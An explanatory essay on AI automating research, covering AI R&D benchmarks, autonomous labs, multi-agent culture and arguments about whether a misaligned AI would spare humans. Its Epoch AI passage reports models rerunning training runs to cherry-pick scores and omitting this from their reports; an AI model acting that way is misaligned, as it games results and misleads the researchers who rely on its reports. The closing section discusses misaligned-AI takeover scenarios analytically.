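AI research is a useful test case that falls between mathematics and fields where results are harder to check. An AI system can train a small model, measure its performance and change the method without waiting for a person or a laboratory. But the measurements are noisy, experiments cost money, and a researcher has to choose which ones to run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this choice separately from programming skill. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and the best of their attempts became the human standard for that task. People and models all had 40 hours on one high-end chip.

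The main measure compares the computing time the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

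Models' final scores relative to experts' have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to exceed it. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, which probably favours the models. They also covered modelling human preferences, where even an excellent experimenter needs data from people.

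Models have done much worse when they had to come up with the method themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

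Sol's method initially seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. With equal training time it achieved 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This makes a useless method look good, because the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical result even if the method has no effect. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its report at all.

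This matters for any system meant to learn without people. Here the measurements came from a computer, but the models could still choose which ones to count. A later model trained on those reports would have learned that two ineffective methods worked. Owen and Bye found the problem by reading the models' transcripts.

The test may also be harsher than it sounds. Researchers publish their successes, so the human method was one of the better results from a field where most ideas fail, and no human team tried to match it under the same conditions. The test covers only one task. Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human method in training. They still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea can't have been their only difficulty.

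Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system whose version of one piece of low-level code for the biology model AlphaFold ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The same essay contrasts such work with Muon, a new training method invented by people in 2024, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

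These findings may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The hardest ability to measure is recognising a good research question, because there is no score to compare. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge pairs of research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which the judges had fairly strong views. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models propose research based on papers available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions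 but fell far short on specific approaches.

Both tests use human researchers as the standard. That makes sense for an assistant meant to help them, but the scores can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one that nobody else has had. Under IdeaTaste's scoring, a model would lose marks for proposing something better than anything people published in 2026.

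## Can AI systems collect their own evidence from the physical world?

In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes show whether a new idea is right, but in chemistry or biology, usually only an experiment can. If AI systems could run experiments without help, they could keep learning about nature even if people stopped studying it.

In an automated laboratory, often called a self-driving lab, software proposes an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurements to choose the next experiment. ARIA's Albert follows the same process in virtual worlds, without physical supplies or robots to maintain. In a physical lab, people also have to choose the goal, order supplies, repair the machines and rule out dangerous experiments.

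### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders like those in batteries. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which the lab tried to make 57 compounds. Calculations had predicted that these would be stable or nearly so, but the lab's software had no recipes for them.

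For each compound, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients that had worked for similar materials, and a second model chose the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and took it to an X-ray machine. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, so software could use the pattern to estimate how much of the product was the intended compound. If the estimate was less than half, another program proposed new recipes.

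This program learned from the lab's own results. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and skipped any recipe that would lead to a failure it had already recorded. That could cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

By the corrected count, the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and made 36 of the 57 compounds. Thirty of them came from recipes based on the human literature, and the other six came from recipes based on the lab's own earlier results. Most failures involved reactions that were too slow. People made two more compounds by regrinding some failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

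According to Chemistry World, the original version of the paper reported 41 new compounds, and Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the analysis. He and others went through the results one by one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the lab hadn't made any new materials.

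Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerns disorder in crystals. In a mixed crystal of table salt and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms share the same positions at random. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets lists only orderly crystals, where each element has its own positions, because the calculations can't represent a fraction of an atom. A computer can therefore predict a "new" orderly compound when chemists have known the disordered version for years, and the two can have nearly identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained two thirds of the claimed successes. In their view, anyone claiming a new material has to test whether known materials would explain the pattern just as well.

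In their *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and stood by 36 of 40 identifications. They also count a partly disordered version of a compound as a success, so some of the remaining disagreement is about what the lab was supposed to make.

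The robots had mostly worked. The weak points were the interpretation of the results and the claim of novelty, and it took chemists outside the project to notice. Without their criticism, a lab that used such results to plan its next experiments could have relied on dozens of mistaken claims of discovery.

### A language model runs a protein lab

In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a study in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic lab in Boston. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-open bacteria instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to improve by intuition. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the lab tested 36,000 recipes in six months and made a standard green fluorescent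 protein at 40% less cost than with the best published recipe.

GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each recipe. A program rejected designs that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots then dispensed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed, which depends on how much protein has formed. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Only two of 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two kinds of sugar.

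Staff did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the bacterial extract and loaded the ingredients. Early on, copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, so staff changed several stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate. GPT-5 suggested over 20 extra ingredients, and staff bought the ones that were commercially available.

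Before the fourth of six rounds, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and a new preprint in which human scientists described the best recipe so far. They had also just improved the extract and the DNA that encodes the protein. Results then jumped, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because so many were made at once. GPT-5 had already suggested several of the key ingredients before seeing the preprint, so it wasn't simply copying it.

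The headline saving is easier to judge when split into two parts:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre.

The older recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded about 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram. The new one yielded 3.04 grams at $422 a gram, which implies a cost of about $1,280 a litre. Roughly half of the drop in cost per gram came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

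Most of the saving on the mixture came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, which had made up over 90% of the older recipe's cost. But the standard setup put the same amount of both in every reaction, so GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, though its recipes had to work with them. The older recipe's yield is also the published figure, so differences between the two labs' extracts could explain part of the gain. GPT-5 found good recipes, but the 40% came from the model and a skilled staff working together.

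The table sets out who did what in the two labs.

| Task | A-Lab | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | people | people |
| Proposing experiments | models trained on published recipes, then a search program | GPT-5 |
| Running them | robots | robots, with instructions that staff wrote |
| Measuring | X-ray machine and software, with later checks by people | light sensor and software |
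| Deciding what to try next | search program | GPT-5 |
| Supplies and repairs | people | people |
| Safety and other limits | people chose only materials that are stable in air | people set the permitted ingredients and volumes |

### Designing proteins and testing them

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins to attach to chosen targets. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*.

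Anthropic had published a similar result in August. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview worked on each target for one or two days, using open-source design software and a long human-written prompt explaining how such projects work. The models submitted 30 designs per target, and two outside companies made and measured the proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets.

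A success rate of 11% is more useful than it sounds when testing is cheap. If each of 30 designs has an 11% chance of binding, and the chances are independent, then the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.89³⁰ ≈ 97%.

In practice the chances aren't independent, because a wrong idea about the target could spoil all 30 designs. But the calculation shows why a model can be wrong most of the time and still be a good designer, as long as a lab checks its designs.

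Proteins designed by AI still need to be tested in the lab. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, says that computer tests of such models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean better proteins. Even a protein that binds its target needs much more development before it can become a medicine.

### Keeping a lab running

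New automated labs keep opening, including one that the University of Nottingham built for materials research (Attwood, 2026, *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*). But none of the labs described here can maintain itself.

At the A-Lab, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop work in the middle of the night. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could switch it on. People still choose the direction of the research.

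Most lab robots carry out their movements without checking the result, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning*, a 2026 paper on a module called LIRA for self-driving laboratories. If a robot misses a rack by a centimetre, it may carry on as if the tube were in place. LIRA uses a model that interprets camera images to find objects and inspect the robot's work.

Carrying out an experiment is also harder than planning one. AutoLabs, a system that turns a chemist's plain-English request into instructions for a robot, could load working instructions for four of five test experiments every time. But R&D World reports that the physical robot could fully carry out only two of the five.

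AI systems also still struggle to plan lab work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could design pieces of DNA for cells to copy and work out the laboratory steps for making them. GPT-6 Astra passed about 31% of the time overall at its highest reasoning setting. That is too low for a lab without a biologist, though in a real lab the model could also learn from its failures.

### How robots learn

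A robot that could clean up a spill or free a jammed rack would replace the graduate student. Engineers can't program a movement for every accident, so they try to train robots to handle unfamiliar situations.

The most direct way to teach a robot a task is by demonstration. A person steers the robot's arms remotely through the task, such as folding a shirt, and the robot learns to predict the person's movements from its camera images, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Each hour of this data takes at least an hour of a person's time. Small errors also add up. A robot that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finishes the whole task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The demonstrations are little help once the robot drifts into a position they didn't cover.

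Video of people at work is far more plentiful than data from robots, but it doesn't record how hard a hand squeezed a bottle or which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Developers therefore use it mainly to teach models general patterns before training them on robot data.

Robots can practise in a simulation with nobody watching. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once, trained them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and then transferred the skill to a real robot. This works less well for wet cloth or a sticky lid, because their physics is harder to simulate accurately and the robot learns movements that fail on the real object.

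A robot's own trials always have the right physics. But they take real time and wear out parts, and someone often has to put everything back before the next attempt.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described a method called Recap that combines demonstrations with a robot's own trials. After people demonstrated a task, the robot practised it, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. If the prediction fell from 50 steps to 30 after a movement that took 10, the movement had saved 10 steps. The robot learned to make such movements more often.

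Each round of practice with T-shirts and shorts consisted of 300 attempts without human correction. For cardboard boxes, people stepped in during 360 of the 960 attempts in each round. Recap more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

Most of the robot's training data still came from people. The robot started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while two rounds of 300 attempts, at a few minutes each, added only a few dozen hours. As with Absolute Zero's self-play, practice improved a system that had already learned a great deal from people. These robots could keep improving at tasks they could already partly do, but nobody has shown that one could learn to run a laboratory this way from scratch.

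### Why thinking faster doesn't always help

Claims about the speed of automated labs may be overstated. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) reported that the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person, and Sisson puts its current speed at about 100 times a human researcher's. But the lab tested 21 recipes a day in its 17-day run. If that was 100 times a person's pace, a chemist would need almost five days per recipe, which seems slow for someone who can put several samples in a furnace at once.

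Ginkgo's lab tested about 200 recipes a day, but running experiments in parallel doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. Suppose planning a round takes one hour, loading and measuring take three, and the reactions take 20. A model that planned instantly would shorten the round from 24 hours to 23, or by about 4%.

The project ran six rounds in six months, much slower than that limit, so the reactions themselves were not the main delay. Each round included dozens of plates, and staff changed the ingredients and equipment along the way. Better automation could have shortened the project a lot, but it could not have allowed many more than one full round a day.

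Other questions have much longer minimum times.

| Question | Typical time for one answer |
|---|---|
| Does this program pass its tests? | seconds or minutes |
| Does this recipe make the powder? | 4 hours of heating in the A-Lab, plus handling |
| Does this mixture make more protein? | 20 hours |
| Does this treatment help mice to live longer? | about three years |
| Does this drug prevent heart attacks? | often about five years |

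AI planning is already quick compared with lab work. GPT-6 Astra typically took about eight minutes and cost about $2 per attempt at a protocol in *BenchBench-Cloning*, while bacteria carrying a new piece of DNA usually need a night to grow into visible colonies.

Clinical trials show how far money can replace time. Suppose that 10% of patients have a heart attack within five years, and researchers want to know whether a drug lowers this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

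*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who have a heart attack without and with the drug. The answer is about 3,200. If heart attacks happen at a steady rate, only 2% and 1.6% of patients have one in the first year, so a one-year trial would need about 17,300 people in each group. A sponsor with enough money and volunteers could thus get the answer four years earlier, provided that the drug starts working at once. But no number of volunteers could show within a year that a drug causes cancer after ten.

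Failures also cost much more in such trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, close to the success rate of GPT-6's protein designs. But a lab can test 30 proteins side by side and discard the failures, while a company may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars learning that one drug doesn't work.

A cleverer system could still save time by running fewer experiments, as the A-Lab did when it skipped recipes that led to known dead ends. It could also look for early signs of success, such as lower cholesterol, instead of waiting to count heart attacks. Researchers can trust an early sign only if longer studies have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters. The drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, but Pfizer stopped its main trial in 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it.

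The cost of materials also limits how much evidence AI systems can collect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that chemicals become the limiting factor when a lab can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team needs for dozens. Smith and colleagues likewise found that such a lab spends more on reagents and disposable equipment than on staff. Cheaper AI researchers would do little to reduce spending on materials directly, though they might waste fewer chemicals.

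### Questions about people

Instruments can provide data about melting points, crystals and green proteins that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If robots learned to maintain the equipment and obtain the supplies, AI systems could in principle keep studying these subjects without people.

The heart drug is different because researchers have to test it on people. The patients needn't write or judge anything, since blood tests and hospital instruments can record the effects. Animals, cells in a dish and computer models can narrow down the candidates first, but a drug can do what its designers intended and still harm patients, as torcetrapib did.

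Other questions depend on what people think as well as on their bodies. Doctors can count how often a painkiller causes nausea, but only patients can say whether the relief is worth the nausea. Language models can guess patients' answers from old surveys, but like an outdated AI judge, they may miss a change in attitudes.

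## Could AI systems carry on a culture of their own?

When one AI system learns something from an experiment, other systems benefit only if the finding reaches them and they can build on it. People pass findings on by teaching, copying and writing. If AI systems did the same among themselves, their shared knowledge could keep growing without new human contributions.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AI models did not yet have a real culture of their own. Dwarkesh Patel had asked him, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, about Quintin Pope's argument that AI training already includes culture. Karpathy imagined models keeping a giant scratchpad of what they learn, or writing books for other models to read, but thought they were still too much like gifted children to manage it. He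 also said that nobody had got language models to learn by setting problems for each other. R-Zero had in fact done so two months earlier, though with increasingly unreliable answers.

### How many learners a skill needs

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a simple model of how a population keeps or loses a skill. For example, *N* people might learn to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

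Let *a* be how far the most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill, and let *b* measure how widely learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a lopsided bell curve called a Gumbel distribution. On this curve, the best of *N* people is on average *b* ln *N* above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. Those who copy that person end up *a* − 0.577*b* below them on average. Adding the gain and subtracting the loss gives

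change in mean skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

If *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, the skill improves from one generation to the next only when there are more than about 616 learners, and declines when there are fewer. The threshold depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is higher for skills that are hard to copy.

| *a*/*b* | Learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

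A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills first and may keep improving at easy ones. Each additional learner also helps less than the last. Doubling *N* adds only 0.69*b* to the change in skill, while doubling *b* doubles the whole positive term.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians were available to learn any one skill. According to the table,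 that is enough for a ratio of 7 but not 8.

Some archaeologists reject this explanation. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only tools we know the Tasmanians stopped making. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, so the evidence doesn't fit a general loss of difficult skills. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people seek out the best expert, because many field studies suggest that people learn mainly from their parents. If everyone learned only from a parent, the link between population size and skill would disappear.

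The critics count eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, and only two found that it mattered. But one of the critics, Mark Collard, had earlier found the predicted effect. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools.

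The model may be useful for thinking about AI even if it describes Tasmania poorly. Its least realistic assumption about people, that everyone copies the best performer, is easy to satisfy with software. A developer can test a thousand versions of a program and give the best one to every agent.

### A million copies of one model

Copying a file loses nothing, so *a* is zero. Every copy is identical, so *b* is zero too, and the equation gives no change in skill for any number of agents. One surviving copy of a program preserves the whole skill, whereas the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but couldn't build them. But exact copying doesn't improve anything. Improvement requires agents that try changes and some way to tell which ones worked.

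But agents don't always share files. If one agent summarizes what it learned and another works from the summary, details can go missing, as they do between people.

A large number of agents should be a great advantage in the search for improvements, since they can keep the best result and discard the rest. How much it helps depends on how different their attempts are. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve. The best of a million independent attempts will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Now suppose that the agents are copies of one model, with the same habits and blind spots, so that 90% of the variance is common to all of them. Only the remaining 10% separates one attempt from another, and the best of the million is just

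4.9 × √0.1 ≈ 1.5

standard deviations above average. Ten independent attempts would do as well. The 90% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows how quickly similarity can cancel out numbers.

Karpathy thinks the similarity is severe. He describes models' output as "silently collapsed", meaning that each answer looks fine but together the answers cover very little of what one could say. For example, he says ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. He also says that if a model writes ten reflections on a book chapter, they are much the same, so training on more of them soon stops helping. He doesn't claim this is impossible to fix. Developers could reward variety, but a model pushed too far might start making up its own language, and most paying customers don't need ten different answers.

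The way AI systems inherit knowledge could make the problem worse. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains that when many learners copy one teacher, the number of people who effectively contribute to a culture can be much smaller than the total population. A new model release is an extreme case because millions of running copies inherit everything from one set of weights.

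Copies can grow different, though, because an agent that spends a month repairing water pumps will collect different notes from one that spends it on tax returns. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models human populations that develop tools separately and then come into contact, and finds that they can combine those tools into further inventions. By analogy, a developer might get more from a million agents by dividing them into groups that work separately for a while before sharing results.

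### Stories passed from model to model

Researchers have tested what happens to text as AI agents pass it along. Unlike the model-collapse experiments, these tests don't involve retraining, so any change in the text comes from how the models rewrite what they receive.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave 20 human-written texts to chains of language models. In each chain, the first model rewrote the text and passed its version to the next, for 50 steps. Some chains had to rephrase the text, others to take inspiration from it, and others to continue it. The researchers then compared properties of the first and last texts, such as length and reading difficulty, by fitting the line

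final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is close to zero, the starting text hardly affects the result. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text towards the same value, *I*/(1 − *s*), called an attractor. Suppose that reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, has *I* = 12 and *s* = 0.2. After one run of the process, a children's story at level 5 would be at 13 and a legal text at level 20 would be at 16. Further runs would bring both closer to 15.

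The researchers found an attractor in every case they tested. Rude language disappeared almost immediately. Texts grew longer with some models and shorter with others. The attractors were weakest when models had to rephrase a text and strongest when they could continue it as they liked, so texts became more alike when models had more freedom. The experiment used small or older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and did not reward better texts. Current models may have different or weaker attractors.

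How agents are connected also affects how varied their culture stays. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), groups of ten agents read one another's stories and wrote new ones for ten generations. The stories became more alike, fastest when every agent read everyone else's and slowest when the agents sat in a circle and read only their neighbours'. Asking for stories as different as possible prevented this convergence. The researchers ran each setup only five times and call the results preliminary, but studies of human networks have found the same pattern. Fast sharing spreads a good idea quickly but also leaves fewer alternatives to it.

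For some purposes, AI systems need to become alike. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli paired language models at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Whole groups settled on one name without any agent in charge. Sometimes a group strongly favoured a name that single models had shown no preference for, and a small minority that kept using a different name could switch the group to it. AI agents can therefore establish conventions that nobody taught them. But this isn't yet cumulative culture, because no name is better than another.

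### Groups that talk for a thousand rounds

Conversation might be a better source of new ideas than copying, since agents can disagree with and inspire one another. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai et al., 2026) tested this by letting three copies of a model interact for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents had no task. They were told that they were in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted.

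The researchers turned the text into vectors that represent its meaning and compared later rounds with the first ten. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. In the original version of the study, from May 2026, the second half of the conversations had an average similarity of 0.75 to the opening, compared with 0.29 for Reddit discussion threads.

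That comparison made the models look worse than they were, because the threads and the simulations differed in topic and length. In a revised version, the team had models continue six Reddit discussions and compared equal amounts of text. People still strayed further from their starting point, but the gap was only 0.14. The revision also added newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Across the long simulations, the similarity between late text and the opening averaged about 0.81, and the team found no sign that more capable models did better.

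Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, and none reliably widened the range of meanings. They mixed models from different companies, gave agents the biographies of famous scholars, and assigned the roles of explorer, critic and keeper of neglected ideas. Raising the temperature to 2 produced gibberish. A model trained to be more varied repeated nonsense words, different ones in each run. Groups of five or ten agents used more words than groups of three but didn't consistently cover more ideas, as one would expect if extra copies add little variety. A single agent talking to itself also got stuck, so agreement between agents can't be the whole explanation.

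These results are good evidence that models don't become endlessly inventive just by talking. They are weaker evidence about discovery, as Kong and colleagues accept, because the agents had nothing to find out and no way to show that one idea was better than another. Staying near the opening topic can even be useful. Byrnes's mathematicians in their locked building would score badly on this measure if they spent the whole month on one theorem. The copies of Gemini in *Stellar Colosseum* also stuck to one problem for 15 rounds and produced a draft proof.

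### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger and messier test. It opened in January 2026, and about 2.6 million agents had registered by February, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones over the first eight months, with 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Their activity had many of the statistical patterns found in human communities. But it is unclear how independent the agents are, since people set them up and may be responsible for some of the posts.

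Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the average content of posts on the site soon stopped changing from day to day, but individual posts remained varied and new phrases kept replacing old ones. The stable average means little by itself, because averaging thousands of posts would smooth out daily differences on a human site too. More interestingly, agents hardly influenced one another. Replies and votes had little effect on what an agent wrote next, and no agent stayed influential for long. Agents didn't agree on who the important figures were, and they made up some of the references they gave.

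*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the activity of 148,000 agents during the first month and reached a different conclusion. It found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Both studies could be right, because an agent may learn to follow the template for posts in one forum while still writing about whatever its owner's instructions suggest.

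Neither result shows a growing body of knowledge, which would require agents to get better at something because of what earlier agents had posted. If agents mostly ignore one another, useful discoveries will spread slowly. The variety on Moltbook may also come in large part from the many people who wrote the agents' instructions, in which case it isn't evidence that agents can maintain variety by themselves.

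### Keeping what works

Shared memory is the easiest part of a culture for machines. Voyager, a 2023 system based on GPT-4, played Minecraft and saved each working program to a library of skills. It could load the library in a new world and combine old skills to do new tasks. A different agent also did better when the researchers gave it Voyager's library. The library is close to the scratchpad that Karpathy, two years later, said was missing, but it held only one agent's skills in one game. A single handover between agents also doesn't show that a library can keep improving over many generations.

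Voyager's library was useful because the game showed whether a program had worked. Without such a test, a shared memory collects mistakes as easily as discoveries, and perfect copying preserves both. These mistakes include misleading reports like the one Fable 5 wrote in Epoch AI's test.

Agents also need a reason to try something different from what is already in the library. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that competition can provide one. When many animals rely on the same food, an animal that finds another source does better, and developers can reproduce this by reducing the reward for a strategy as more agents use it. Arms races have a similar effect. Faster cheetahs favour faster prey, which in turn favour still faster cheetahs, so neither side runs out of things to improve. Two teams of agents, one attacking a computer system and the other defending it, could push each other to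 improve in the same way.

The researchers don't think this is enough. Contests between two opponents tend to settle into a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers expect lasting progress to need competition, cooperation and social learning together, among groups as well as individuals, which is much harder to engineer than a shared folder.

Fresh variety can also come from instruments and from agents doing different jobs. In fields such as programming, agents can test what they find and pass on only what works. Agents could also build up a collection of jokes, but without a human audience they would have only their own judgement about which to keep, and after enough generations people might not find any of them funny.

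## Would a need for human information restrain a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI that killed everyone would lose whatever only living people can tell it. Some writers think this would be reason enough to spare humanity, even for an AI that didn't care about people at all. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The AI wants information that people produce.
2. Only living people can supply it.
3. It is worth more to the AI than the cost of keeping people alive.
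4. The AI has to leave people well and free to get it.

If any of the first three is false, the AI has no reason of this kind to keep anyone alive. If only the last is false, it might keep people in captivity. An AI could still spare people for other reasons, such as caring about them or needing them to run its power stations.

### Why an AI might want people around

In a survey of proposals for dealing with AI risk, the researcher Kaj Sotala collected arguments of this sort under the heading "They Will Need Us". One of the oldest is from the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would need human labour to help them reproduce. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave two other reasons in an interview. First, it is very hard to remove every dependency from a complex system, so an AI might not know what it would lose without people. Second, people would eventually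 rebuild the machines if they all disappeared, so keeping people would be a kind of backup.

Keeping humans as a backup would help the AI only if the machines they rebuilt shared its aims. An AI that aims to make paperclips would gain nothing if people later built one that aims to make screwdrivers. Vinge's point about dependencies is harder to dismiss, because it assumes only that the AI is unsure what it needs.

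Miller and Turchin make a similar argument in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a letter to an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. They argue that people could find mistakes the AI can't see in itself, because people start from different assumptions. Their example is a superhuman Go program that blundered when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. But the researchers found those positions with an automated search, so another program might be able to find the AI's mistakes without people.

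*AI Needs Us?* concludes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would have to keep people and watch them. It assumes that the AI would want to learn as much as possible, and argues that human life may be too complex to compress or predict. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A million repetitions of "ab" have very low complexity, but the shortest full description of a person's life may be about as long as the life itself. Human society may also be computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find out what it will do without running it step by step. Small causes can also have large effects. For example, predicting the ninth collision on a billiard table requires allowing for the gravity of someone standing beside it.

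Another version of the argument compares humanity to training data. By running simulations, an AI can only work out the consequences of information it already has, while human civilisation contains patterns the AI didn't create. The AI would also have a reason not to interfere, because interfering would mix its own output into the data, much as machine-written text gets into the web pages developers collect.

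The best-known version of this argument comes from Elon Musk. In July 2023 he said that his new company, xAI, would try to build a "maximally curious" AI, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than people.

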